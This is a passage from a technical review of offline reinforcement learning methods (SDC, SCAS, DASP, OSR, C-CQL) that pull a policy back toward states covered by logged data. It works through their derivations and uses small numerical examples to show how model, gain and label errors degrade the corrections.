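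Zhang and colleagues point out that their method would differ from an ordinary policy constraint even without the noise. It constrains the state an action leads to rather than the action's similarity to logged actions, so an action absent from the log is acceptable if it leads to a familiar state. The policy can therefore improve on the behaviour policy, but the forward model has to predict correctly for an action missing from its training data at that state.

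### SCAS: aiming for the better logged outcomes

SDC's target does not favor good outcomes over bad ones. If the robot in the log sometimes stumbled after a particular posture, the generator will sometimes produce a stumble. SCAS, by Mao and colleagues, weights the target towards high-value next states and does not use the generator.

Let $N(s'|s)$ be the distribution of next states that follow $s$ in the log, the same distribution that SDC's generator approximates. The SCAS target is a reweighted version of it. One way to derive it is to look for the distribution $N^*$ with the highest expected value, minus a charge for departing from $N$:

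$$\max_{N^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N^*}[V(s')] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,N(\cdot|s)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\alpha$ sets how cheap departures are. Differentiating with respect to $N^*(s'|s)$, with a multiplier $\mu$ that keeps the total probability at 1, gives

$$V(s') - \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\log\frac{N^*(s'|s)}{N(s'|s)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0,$$

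and solving for $N^*$ gives

$$N^*(s'|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,N(s'|s)\,e^{\alpha V(s')}, \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N(\cdot|s)}\big[e^{\alpha V(s')}\big].$$

Suppose a state has two possible successors, one with probability 0.9 and value 10, and the other with probability 0.1 and value 12. With $\alpha = 0$, the target is the logged distribution, so the better successor's share is 0.1. That share rises to 0.45 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.98 with $\alpha = 3$. A successor with zero probability in $N$ keeps zero probability however high its estimated value, so the target stays within the support of the data.

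The exponential also magnifies mistakes in the value function. With $\alpha = 3$, overestimating one successor's value by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20.

### Why SCAS needs no generator

The policy should make the predicted next state, starting from $\hat{s}$, follow $N^*$. SCAS measures the mismatch by

$$\text{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,M(\cdot|\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s}))\big) = \mathbb{E}_{N^*}[\log N^*(s'|s)] - \mathbb{E}_{N^*}[\log M(s'|\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s}))],$$

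where $M(s'|\hat{s},a)$ is the probability that the forward model assigns to $s'$. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising $\mathbb{E}_{N^*}[\log M]$. That still calls for samples from $N^*$, but $N^*$ is only a reweighted $N$, and the logged pairs $(s,s')$ are already samples from $N$. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\,\log M\big(s'|\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})\big)\right].$$

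Each target is now a next state that actually occurred, with more weight on the valuable ones. This is possible because $N^*$ comes first in the divergence. If $M$ came first, the calculation would need the probability of each predicted state under $N^*$, and estimating that would require another learned model.

If the forward model is a Gaussian with fixed variance, its log-probability is a negative squared distance plus a constant. Maximising the objective then means minimising

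$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\Big[\omega(s,s')\,\big\|M(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})) - s'\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\omega$ is the weight. If several successors are possible, the best single prediction is their weighted average, which need not be a state from the log.

Equation 19 of Mao and colleagues' paper, which defines the correction term, is missing a minus sign. Equation 20 maximises an objective that includes this term, so without the minus sign, maximisation would push the predicted state away from the target.

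The factor $Z(s)$ is a problem in continuous settings because each state typically appears in the log only once. Its only recorded successor then receives a weight of exactly 1, whatever that successor's value. To favour good outcomes, the method has to compare transitions from similar states. Replacing $Z(s)$ with $e^{\alpha V(s)}$ does this, since the weight becomes $e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}$, which is above 1 when a step led to a state of higher value and below 1 when it led to a state of lower value. The policy network then generalises across neighbouring states, and the better transitions influence it more.

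Mao and colleagues want this one term to suppress unfamiliar actions as well, which SDC does with conservative Q-learning. When the noise is close to zero, an action scores well only if the model predicts that it leads to the logged next state $s'$, and most unfamiliar actions should lead elsewhere. The method therefore depends more on the forward model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action leads to $s'$, the term encourages that action.

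### Scoring the prediction by density

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced a newer method, DASP, which rewards the policy for actions whose predicted next state lies in any dense region of the data, instead of using a specific target.

DASP uses two encoders and one decoder. One encoder turns a state and an action into a code, and the other turns the next state into a code. Training brings the two codes for a transition closer together, keeps the first close to a standard Gaussian, and teaches the decoder to reconstruct the next state. The first encoder and the decoder together serve as a forward model. To score an action at a perturbed state, DASP predicts the next state and computes the training loss on the perturbed state, the action and the prediction. A low loss counts as high density. A clipping threshold keeps the policy from seeking denser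 regions once the density is sufficient.

This addresses the complaint that SDC is too strict, since the left-foot posture would no longer be penalized for not also matching the right-foot one. But it does little about model error, because the predicted next state still comes from a learned model at a perturbed state, and the score measures how ordinary that prediction looks. The reconstruction term of the loss is especially weak evidence, because the decoder is reconstructing a state it just generated from the same code. If the model wrongly predicts that a stumble ends in a normal stride, the stumble can get a good score.

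The paper criticises SCAS and the inverse-model method OSR as highly sensitive to the accuracy of their dynamics models, which are hard to learn offline and prone to compounding errors. The concern about accuracy also applies to DASP. The objection about compounding errors is weaker for SCAS because it is a one-step method.

### Which learned parts extrapolate

A network can be unreliable because its input is unfamiliar, or because its output is wrong even at a familiar input. SDC and SCAS expose their learned parts to these risks in different places:

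| Learned part | Use in SDC | Use in SCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Perturbed states with the policy's actions | Perturbed states with the policy's actions |
| Next-state generator | Logged states, but its outputs may never have occurred | None, since logged next states replace it |
| Value weights in the target | None | Logged next states, where the estimates may still be wrong |
| Q-function in the policy's loss | Logged states with the policy's actions, and a conservative penalty | Logged states with the policy's actions |
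| Policy | Logged and perturbed states | Logged and perturbed states |

SCAS removes one source of error by replacing the generator, since its targets are logged outcomes rather than states generated by a network. However, it has to rely on value estimates to rank those outcomes. Both methods still depend on the forward model at pairs $(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$ for which the log has no outcome. Ensemble disagreement could flag some of these pairs, but SDC's algorithm does not discard predictions on which the ensemble members disagree.

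### The gradient depends on the response to the action

Even an accurate predicted state does not guarantee a useful correction, because training also needs to know how that state would change if the policy acted differently. Let $g$ be the target and take half the squared distance as the penalty. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \,\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|M(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - g\big\|^2 = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \big(M(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - g\big), \qquad \hat{a} = \pi_\theta(\hat{s}).$$

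The last factor gives the predicted state's distance and direction from the target. The middle factor, the model's *action Jacobian*, gives the rate at which each part of the predicted state changes with each part of the action. With other distance measures, such as the MMD, the last factor changes but the Jacobian remains.

Ordinary model training fits the predicted states but does not directly fit the Jacobian, so a small prediction error does not bound the error in the Jacobian. For example, adding $0.01\sin(200a)$ to a perfect model changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but changes its derivative with respect to $a$ by up to 2.

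A more realistic problem arises when the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state. As an illustration, let the true system be $s' = s + a$ and let every logged action be $a = -0.5s$. All the logged transitions then satisfy $s' = 0.5s$, and each of these models fits them perfectly:

- $s' = s + a$, the true system;
- $s' = 2s + 3a$, which exaggerates the effect of the action;
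- $s' = -a$, which reverses it.

At $s = 2$ the logged action is −1, and all three models correctly predict a next state of 1. If the target is 0, the policy needs a more negative action. The reversed model's gradient instead pushes the policy towards a less negative action, and training settles at $a = 0$, which leaves the real system at 2. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help, and all three models would show no error on held-out data from it. Variation in the logged actions would distinguish the models, so datasets that mix many policies or include random exploration should have less of this problem.

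The same problem arises outside state correction. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) argues that accurate predictions of return are useless on their own for improving a policy that follows the gradient of those predictions. Its method trains a value function to have the right gradient with respect to the action. It computes the targets for that gradient by differentiating through a learned dynamics model, so it also depends on how the model's predictions change with the action.

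Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how dynamics errors affect the policy gradient in a small linear system, $s' = As + Ba$. The policy was $a = \theta s$, and the reward was highest when the state reached zero. They changed the model's value of $B$, which describes the effect of the action, and compared the resulting gradient with the true one. Even small errors in $B$ could reverse the gradient's sign. A reversed sign matters more than a wrong magnitude because even the smallest gradient step then makes the policy worse.

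Their remedy starts from a real transition and uses the model only to predict how the outcome would change with a different state or action. In their example, this greatly reduced the gradient error. The remedy cancels errors that stay the same across nearby states and actions, such as predictions that are always 0.1 too high. For a single step, however, it doesn't change the model's slope, so if the model predicts the effect of an action in the wrong direction, that error remains. The remedy also needs recent data from a policy close to the current one, which an offline agent cannot collect.

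Over several steps, the Jacobians are multiplied together and their errors can grow. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) measured this on a simple system whose exact gradient is known. At short horizons, looking further ahead reduced the total gradient error because the gradient estimate depended less on an imperfect value function. At long horizons, the dynamics model's errors dominated.

State correction avoids the multiplication by predicting one step. Chen derives a formula for how model error enters the gradient over any number of steps, and for a single step from a fixed state it reduces to

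$$\frac{\partial \hat{s}'_M}{\partial\theta} - \frac{\partial \hat{s}'_T}{\partial\theta} = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial T}{\partial a}\right)\frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\hat{s}'_M$ is the predicted next state and $\hat{s}'_T$ the true one. The error in how the next state responds to the policy comes entirely from the action Jacobian.

Chen concludes that giving a model a structure that shapes its Jacobians matters more than making its predictions more accurate. BlinkMimic's model, for example, predicts a change in velocity and then computes the position from it, much as the simulator does. The experiments support this conclusion only weakly. Removing both that structure and the mirror-image training data did not slow the initial phase of learning and lowered the average return only from 0.860 to 0.854. Chen also found that the model's gradients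 were accurate over the horizon that mattered. But that model kept learning from 4,096 simulated robots running the current policy, so it had fresh data from the states and actions where it needed good gradients. An offline model gets no new data at perturbed states.

### A one-dimensional illustration

The effect of a wrong response is easiest to see with one state variable and one action. The numbers here are an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Near the starting state, let the true dynamics be

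$$s' = s + g\,a,$$

where $g$ is now the true *gain*, the amount by which one unit of action moves the state. The model has gain $h$ instead, so it predicts $s + h\,a$. Let $y$ be the target, and suppose training succeeds completely, so that the predicted next state equals $y$. The policy's action is then

$$a = \frac{y - s}{h}.$$

Putting this action into the true dynamics gives

$$s' = s + \frac{g}{h}(y - s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s' - y = \left(1 - \frac{g}{h}\right)(s - y).$$

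The remaining deviation is $1 - g/h$ times the old one, so it shrinks only if $g/h$ lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose the data cover states from 0.8 to 1.2, the target is 1, and a disturbance has pushed the system to 2. The model's gain is $h = 1$, which is correct inside the data. The policy therefore chooses $a = -1$. The outcome depends on the true gain at $s = 2$:

| True gain $g$ at $s=2$ | Predicted next state | True next state | Result |
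|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | Full recovery |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 | Closer, but still outside the data |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Overshoots, but ends closer than it began |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Overshoots and ends further away |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Moves in the wrong direction |

In every row, the predicted state is in the middle of the data and the penalty is zero, so a plausibility check on the prediction would pass all five. The actual state lands between 0.8 and 1.2 in one step only if the true gain is within 20 per cent of the model's.

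With a true gain of 2.5, training at first moves the policy in the right direction. An action of −0.4 would bring the real system to 1, but the model predicts 1.6, so training continues until the action reaches −1 and overshoots. With a gain of −0.5, every training step that moves the action away from zero makes the real outcome worse.

Gains can change like this in physical systems. Motor saturation lowers the gain, and geometry can reverse its sign. Extending a leg against the ground pushes the trunk sideways, away from the foot, so the trunk moves further right if it is to the right of the foot and further left if it is to the left. A model trained only on leans to one side may predict the same response for leans to the other, which gets the sign wrong.

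An error in the gain leaves a fixed fraction of the deviation uncorrected. With $g/h = 0.3$, a deviation of 0.1 is reduced only to 0.07, and a deviation of 1 only to 0.7. Even if the gain error were the same everywhere, the remaining error would be largest when the agent starts furthest from its target. By contrast, if the model has the right gain but predicts every next state 0.1 too high, the policy lands 0.1 below the target, however large the original deviation was.

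With several state variables, the gains become matrices $G$ and $H$. If $H$ is invertible, the remaining deviation is $(I - GH^{-1})(s - y)$, and correcting one variable can disturb another. Take a model with $H = I$, in which each action moves only its own variable, and a true response of

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first variable is tilt and the second is height. The model predicts that both variables reach their targets. The action does remove a deviation of 1 in tilt in one step, but it leaves the height 0.8 below its target.

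## Correcting through an inverse model

Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR) uses an inverse model instead of a forward model. Given the current state and the state the agent should reach, the inverse model predicts an action that leads there. Jiang and colleagues chose this approach because building a good forward model is often impractical in complicated applications, especially when observations have many dimensions. In HalfCheetah, an inverse model predicts 6 action variables, whereas a forward model has to predict 17 state variables. With camera images, a forward model would have to predict thousands of pixels, while an inverse model would still predict only a handful of torques. However, the inverse model would need two images as input, and the experiments with OSR use only the robots' state variables.

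An inverse model also gives the policy a target action to imitate. No gradient has to pass through a dynamics model, so a wrong action Jacobian cannot reverse a training step. *CDSA* (2024) uses an inverse model similarly. It estimates the direction in which the data become denser, moves the current state slightly that way, and takes the action that the inverse model predicts will reach the new state. According to the paper, this was more reliable than using a forward model's predicted state because it depends on only one predictive network.

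An inverse model can be wrong away from the data in the same way as a forward model. In the earlier one-dimensional example, one unit of action moved the system by $g$, but the model learned a gain of $h$ from the data. An inverse model trained on the same data learns $a = (y-s)/h$, which is the action taken by the policy trained through the forward model, so the true next state misses the target $y$ by the same amount.

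### How OSR trains the inverse model and the policy

For each logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, OSR adds noise to the first state to get $(\hat{s},a,r,s')$. It keeps $s'$ because that is where the agent should end up. OSR then trains the inverse model on the logged and perturbed transitions together. The model learns by regression to predict $a$ from $s'$ and the first state $\tilde{s}$, which is either $s$ or $\hat{s}$. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, like SDC's generator, but it produces actions instead of states.

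In theory, the inverse model follows from Bayes' rule:

$$I(a|s,s') = \frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)}{P_\beta(s'|s)}, \qquad P_\beta(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

Here $P_\beta(s'|s)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy's action leads from $s$ to $s'$. The formula gives the action that the behaviour policy probably took when the system went from $s$ to $s'$. This may not be the action most likely to reach $s'$, because the formula favours actions that the behaviour policy took often.

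The policy then minimises

$$L_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\tilde{s},\pi(\tilde{s}))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(I(\cdot|\tilde{s},s')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)\Big].$$

If both distributions are Gaussian, each action variable contributes

$$\log\frac{\sigma_\pi}{\sigma_I} + \frac{\sigma_I^2 + (\mu_I-\mu_\pi)^2}{2\sigma_\pi^2} - \frac12,$$

which pulls the policy's mean $\mu_\pi$ towards the inverse model's mean $\mu_I$. The published formulas turn the ratio inside the logarithm upside down and lack the minus sign before $Q$. These are presumably misprints, since minimising the printed loss would favour low-value actions and widen the policy without limit.

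OSR trains its Q-functions only on logged transitions, with the same conservative penalty as SDC. But the first term of the policy's loss also evaluates them at perturbed states, so OSR, unlike SDC, relies on value estimates at states where the Q-functions were never trained.

### Theorem 1

Jiang and colleagues argue that matching the inverse model's actions is as good as matching next states directly. Their Theorem 1 concerns a bounded action space and a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the logged state $s$. It states that these two problems have the same solution:

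$$\min_\pi \text{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_\beta(\cdot|s)}\big[I(\cdot|\hat{s},s')\big]\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\Big) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \min_\pi \text{KL}\big(P_\beta(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,P_\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of next states under the learned policy. The problem on the right is SDC's aim with a different distance measure, and with the true dynamics in place of a forward model.

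The theorem assumes that $P_\beta(s'|s)$ changes continuously with $s$ and is positive for every pair of states. From this, Jiang and colleagues infer that the ratio $P_\beta(s'|s)/P_\beta(s'|\hat{s})$ lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, as a Gaussian policy does on a bounded range.

The first assumption is demanding because, read literally, it means that a robot could get from any posture to any other in one step. Continuity alone doesn't keep the ratio near 1. Two bell curves of width 0.01 with centres 0.01 apart are close together, but one width beyond the nearer centre their heights differ by a factor of about 4.5. If $\delta$ is small, the behaviour policy would reach nearly the same next states from $\hat{s}$ as from $s$, so assuming a small $\delta$ means assuming much of the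 recovery in advance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour policy may not be this insensitive to disturbances.

Even under these assumptions, the two solutions are only approximately the same. Suppose that at $\hat{s}$ the robot can push or wait. Pushing leaves it upright with probability 0.9, and waiting with probability 0.1. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, so the robot ends upright from $\hat{s}$ with probability 0.5. From the logged state $s$, that probability is 0.6, so $\delta = 0.2$.

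- To match 0.6 from $\hat{s}$, the policy should push with probability 0.625.
- The exact inverse model gives pushing a probability of 0.9 if the next state is upright and 0.1 if it is not. Averaging over the outcomes from $s$ gives $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and a policy that pushes this often ends upright with probability 0.564.

So a perfect inverse model closes about two thirds of the gap here. The shortfall comes from weighting actions by how often the behaviour policy took them, and it shrinks as $\delta$ decreases.

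### From the theorem to the code

The theorem compares the policy with the average of the inverse model over all the next states that could follow $s$. The implementation instead compares the policy with the inverse model separately for each next state. In their supplement, Jiang and colleagues correctly show that the two versions differ only by terms that do not depend on the policy, so they have the same minimiser.

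They then replace the average over next states with a single sample, the logged $s'$. This adds randomness to each update, although the errors should average out over many similar transitions. The average over actions remains. If some logged transitions require a torque of −1 and others +1, the best-fitting Gaussian policy has its mean at 0, and a torque of 0 may lead to neither destination.

The theorem also assumes the exact inverse model $I(a|\hat{s},s')$, whose formula includes the true dynamics at $\hat{s}$, while the implementation has to learn this model from transitions that the real system never made.

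### OSR-v: acting on values

The variant OSR-v leaves out the policy penalty and changes how the Q-functions learn. It adds the term

$$\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s},s'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\,Q(\tilde{s},a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot|\tilde{s},s')}\,Q(\tilde{s},a)\Big],$$

which lowers the estimated value of the policy's actions and raises that of the inverse model's actions. The policy simply maximises value, so it moves towards the inverse model's actions indirectly.

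On logged states, this term is equivalent to the conservative penalty. The proof uses the identity

$$\sum_{s'} P_\beta(s'|s)\,I(a|s,s') = \pi_\beta(a|s),$$

which means that averaging the inverse model over the outcomes of the behaviour policy gives back the behaviour policy. OSR-v can therefore drop the separate conservative penalty and with it one of the two weights to tune.

According to a second theorem, the OSR-v term approximately raises the value of states that follow $s$ in the log and lowers the value of states that the policy reaches from $\hat{s}$. If rewards are at most 1, the OSR-v objective differs from one that makes these changes exactly by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $200\delta$, while values can reach 100. At perturbed states, no observed reward links the Q-function to an action's real consequences, so a wrong inverse model raises the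 value of the wrong actions.

*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, introduced nearly the same value term. It interprets the term as a compromise between returning to the data and collecting immediate reward, reasoning that going straight back may not be the best move. It also says that its inverse model is pretrained on data from the behaviour policy. If that means logged transitions only, every training label is a real action for a real transition, but $(\hat{s},s')$ is an unfamiliar input to the model. The public code repository for *OSR* lists the OSR-v code as still to come, so it can't be used to check such details.

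### The copied action

OSR trains its inverse model on perturbed states, so they are familiar inputs, but their labels can be wrong. The training data pair $\hat{s}$ and $s'$ with the action $a$ that led from $s$ to $s'$, although in general $a$ does not lead from $\hat{s}$ to $s'$.

For a small perturbation, the size of the mistake follows from two slopes. Let $A$ be the rate at which the next state changes with the current state, and $B$ the rate at which it changes with the action. In one dimension, reaching $s'$ from $\hat{s}$ requires changing the logged action by

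$$\Delta a = -\frac{A}{B}\,(\hat{s}-s).$$

The copied label sets this change to zero, which is correct only if $A = 0$, meaning that the action alone determines where the system ends up.

Copying a logged action to a noisy state can work when the action specifies a target pose. *Grasping with Chopsticks* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained a robot arm by imitation to pick up small objects, and also copied logged actions to noisy states. Each action included a target pose for the gripper, so sending the same pose from a slightly different position brings the arm back to the demonstrated path. Adding the noisy examples raised the success rate from 44 to 72 per cent. A torque doesn't specify a target pose, and applying the same torque to a more tilted trunk usually leaves it more tilted.

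A simple system shows how the wrong labels affect the inverse model. Let $s' = s + a$, where $s$ and $a$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. Add Gaussian noise $n$ with standard deviation 0.1, so that $\hat{s} = s + n$, and train the inverse model only on the perturbed states. The correct action for reaching $s'$ from $\hat{s}$ is $s' - \hat{s} = a - n$, but the label is $a$.

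The best prediction of $a$ has the form $c_1 s' + c_2 \hat{s}$. Least squares gives the equations

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the matrix holds the variances and covariance of $s'$ and $\hat{s}$, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with $a$. The solution is

$$I(\hat{s},s') \approx 0.50\,s' - 0.50\,\hat{s}.$$

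An agent that takes this action covers about half the distance to its target. From $\hat{s} = 0.2$ with a target of 0, it moves to 0.1. The model is given only the gap $s' - \hat{s} = a - n$. Because the action and the noise have equal variance, it predicts an action half the size of the gap and treats the rest as noise.

More data would not help, since this is the best possible fit to the labels. A held-out set with the same copied labels would not reveal the problem. Mixing in an equal number of unperturbed transitions, as OSR does, helps somewhat. The best prediction then covers about 80 per cent of very small gaps but only a little over half of a gap of 0.3, so the largest corrections are still the least complete.

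OSR removes the forward model but still depends on the dynamics through its labels. A correct label for $\hat{s}$ requires knowing how the system responds there, which the forward model was meant to provide. Other methods make the action and the starting state consistent with each other. *CCIL* fixes an action at or near the logged one and uses a learned model to solve for a starting state from which that action leads to a logged state. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) generates new actions that lead from the perturbed state back to the demonstrated path, which takes little computation because its actions are joint positions.

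### What reaches the policy

In the example, the agent had a destination $s'$ to give to the inverse model. OSR's policy has none at deployment. It observes only the current state, so in training it learns an average over all the next states paired with that state. If the inverse model fits its labels perfectly, the identity behind OSR-v has a counterpart in the mixed data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'|\tilde{s}}\big[I(a|\tilde{s},s')\big] = p(a|\tilde{s}),$$

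where $p(a|\tilde{s})$ is the distribution of logged actions paired with $\tilde{s}$. The destination has dropped out. With a perfect fit, the recovery term reduces to behaviour cloning, the direct imitation of logged actions, on a mixture of clean and noisy states.

Whether copying the logged actions produces a recovery depends on the behaviour policy. If the logged states in the example instead had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same as the noise, the original state behind a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ would average $0.5\hat{s}$, so the correct action would average $-0.5\hat{s}$. The logged actions don't depend on the state, so the copied labels would average zero and the agent would not learn to return. A behaviour policy that already counteracts deviations, such as a stable gait, gives better labels, and imitating it can bring the agent back.

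The supplement's ablation is loosely consistent with this account. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, OSR scored 94.7. Replacing the inverse model with noisy behaviour cloning gave 88.3 or 91.8, depending on the version, and OSR without noise scored 92.3. A real network does not fit perfectly, so the inverse model may still contribute something of its own.

### How far small noise helps

The best defence of OSR is that its noise is small. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1 in the original example, the coefficient on $\hat{s}$ is about −0.99, and the agent covers 99 per cent of the distance. On D4RL, OSR uses noise of 0.001 to 0.005, which would make the labels better still. Copied labels can also help when actions don't specify destinations. Ke and colleagues tested noisy imitation in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose tasks mostly use torques, and it improved performance in every environment.

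But the noise has to be small compared with the variation in the logged actions at a given state. When the states are spread widely, the share of the gap that the model covers is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the actions and $\sigma_n$ that of the noise. The earlier example in which every logged action was $a = -0.5s$, so that $s' = 0.5s$, has no such variation. There the rule $a = -s'$ fits all the copied labels perfectly. It ignores $\hat{s}$ altogether, so the deviation remains in full, however small the noise. Weak actuators cause trouble too. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.05$, a perturbation of 0.005 calls for a change of 0.1 in the action.

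Raising the noise to cover larger deviations makes the labels worse. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Hopper's medium-expert data, with the penalty weight at 0.5, raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the score from 112.9 to 17.1. Conservative Q-learning alone scored 111.0. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the score by about 12 points, and raising the noise to 0.1 cut it from 94.6 to 33.6. Wrong labels, blurred policies or bad value estimates at perturbed states could explain these losses, and the tests do not separate the causes. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the noise low and say that neither OSR nor SDC can bring an agent back from states far outside the data.

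## How a recovery target can be wrong

A correction can fail even with a perfect dynamics model if its target is bad. The target may be unreachable from the perturbed state, or it may be an average of several good outcomes that falls where there are no data. Instead of using a fixed target, DASP accepts any predicted state that resembles the training data. This eases both problems but gives the policy more ways to exploit the model's errors.

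### Targets out of reach

SDC and SCAS take the target from the logged state $s$, but the policy has to reach it from the perturbed state $\hat{s}$. Suppose the true system is $s' = s + a$, with actions between −0.1 and 0.1, and the log contains a step from 0 to 0.05. The policy can still reach 0.05 from $\hat{s} = 0.1$, but from $\hat{s} = 0.3$ the closest state it can reach is 0.2, so some penalty remains whichever action it takes.

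Having fewer actions than state variables makes this worse. Take a cart with position $p$ and velocity $v$, whose only action is its acceleration $a$:

$$p' = p + 0.1v + 0.005a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1a.$$

In the log, the cart is at rest at 0, and the noise moves it to $p = 0.1$. An acceleration of −20 would return it to 0 in one step but leave it with a velocity of −2. If position and velocity are weighted equally, the acceleration that minimises the squared distance to the target is only about −0.05, which reduces the displacement by 0.25%. A policy that minimised this distance at every step would need about 140 steps to halve the displacement, even though the model is perfect and the cart could return much faster.

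HalfCheetah has nearly three times as many state variables as action variables, so for most random perturbations no single action leads exactly to the target, however small the noise. The gap to the target shrinks with the noise, which is a good reason to keep the noise small. In SDC, unreachable targets can also raise the weight $\lambda$. If no policy can get the average discrepancy below its limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising and reward has less and less influence on the policy.

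Zhang and colleagues varied the noise in a small two-dimensional square from −1 to 1, with an obstacle between the agent and its goal. Every training trajectory started at a height of 0.8 or below, and the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. Large noise hurt performance. The researchers attribute this to targets that were too far from the predicted next state to give useful guidance. The agent also failed with small noise, because the policy never trained on unfamiliar states.

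Mao and colleagues ran a similar test of SCAS on four AntMaze tasks. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 caused a large drop in performance on all four, and no noise was also worse than a little. The best values were 0.001 and 0.01, and their default for every dataset is 0.003. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a narrower range of useful noise for its method, C-CQL. On expert data for Walker2d and Hopper, 0.001 worked best and 0.01 worst, and the paper recommends keeping the noise below a limit of 0.002 to 0.005, depending on the robot. C-CQL relies on an inverse model, though, so wrong action labels may partly explain the narrower range.

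### How far from the data the training reaches

SCAS normalises the states in every dataset except those for the large AntMaze mazes, so its noise is usually 0.003 standard deviations per variable. If the trunk's tilt had a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the log, the noise would typically tip the robot by 0.03 degrees, a thousandth of a 30-degree tip. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many perturbed states are almost the same as logged ones, which suits the term's other purpose, suppressing unfamiliar actions.

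Very small noise also weakens what the policy learns about returning. The policy cannot tell which logged state a perturbed state came from, so it learns an average over the candidates. If a variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the log, and both it and the noise are Gaussian, the original value behind $\hat{s}$ averages

$$\frac{\hat{s}}{1 + 0.003^2} \approx 0.99999\,\hat{s}.$$

The target then involves almost no return toward the data, except in directions where the data's spread is about as small as the noise. If the hip and knee nearly always move together, for example, the spread around their usual relationship might be as small as 0.003, and the policy would learn to remove half of any deviation from it. So small noise may teach a robot to keep its joints coordinated without teaching it much about recovering from a stumble. With noise of 1, the same calculation gives targets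 that remove half of every deviation, but each target blends widely separated logged states.

A policy may still generalise beyond the states covered by its training noise. Mao and colleagues removed a quarter of a maze from a dataset and started the test runs inside the missing part. SCAS left that area in 22.8 steps on average, against 37.7 for implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method. Noise of 0.003 cannot have covered the area, so the policy must have extrapolated. This was probably an easy case, since a point robot in an open room moves in much the same way everywhere.

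The results for C-CQL are mixed. The researchers trained policies on medium-expert data and then added noise to what the robots observed:

| Robot and observation noise | Conservative Q-learning | SDC | C-CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.01 to 0.02 | 97.3 | 110.8 | 112.2 |
| Hopper, 0.05 to 0.1 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 71.0 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 to 0.1 | 52.0 | 95.6 | 106.7 |

At the highest noise level, correction no longer helped on Hopper but still helped a lot on Walker2d. Noisy observations also differ from a shove, because they don't change the robot's actual posture.

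### Returning at the expense of reward

A target can be reachable and familiar and still not be worth aiming for. C-CQL's authors object that SDC returns to the data mechanically and ignores any reward available at the perturbed state. An agent pushed off its usual path to a spot right beside the goal should go to the goal, but SDC's target would send it back to the path. They propose an "aggressive" version of SDC that subtracts the expected immediate reward from the penalty:

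$$\min_\pi \; \text{dist}\big(M(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})),\,U(s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\big[R(\hat{s},a)\big].$$

C-CQL approximates this objective through its value term. The objection is fair, but the log contains no reward or next state for $(\hat{s},a)$, so a method that tries to maximise reward there relies on another extrapolation. SCAS only partly answers the objection, because its weights favour valuable next states from the log but leave out the reward collected on the way to them.

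### Averages of several outcomes

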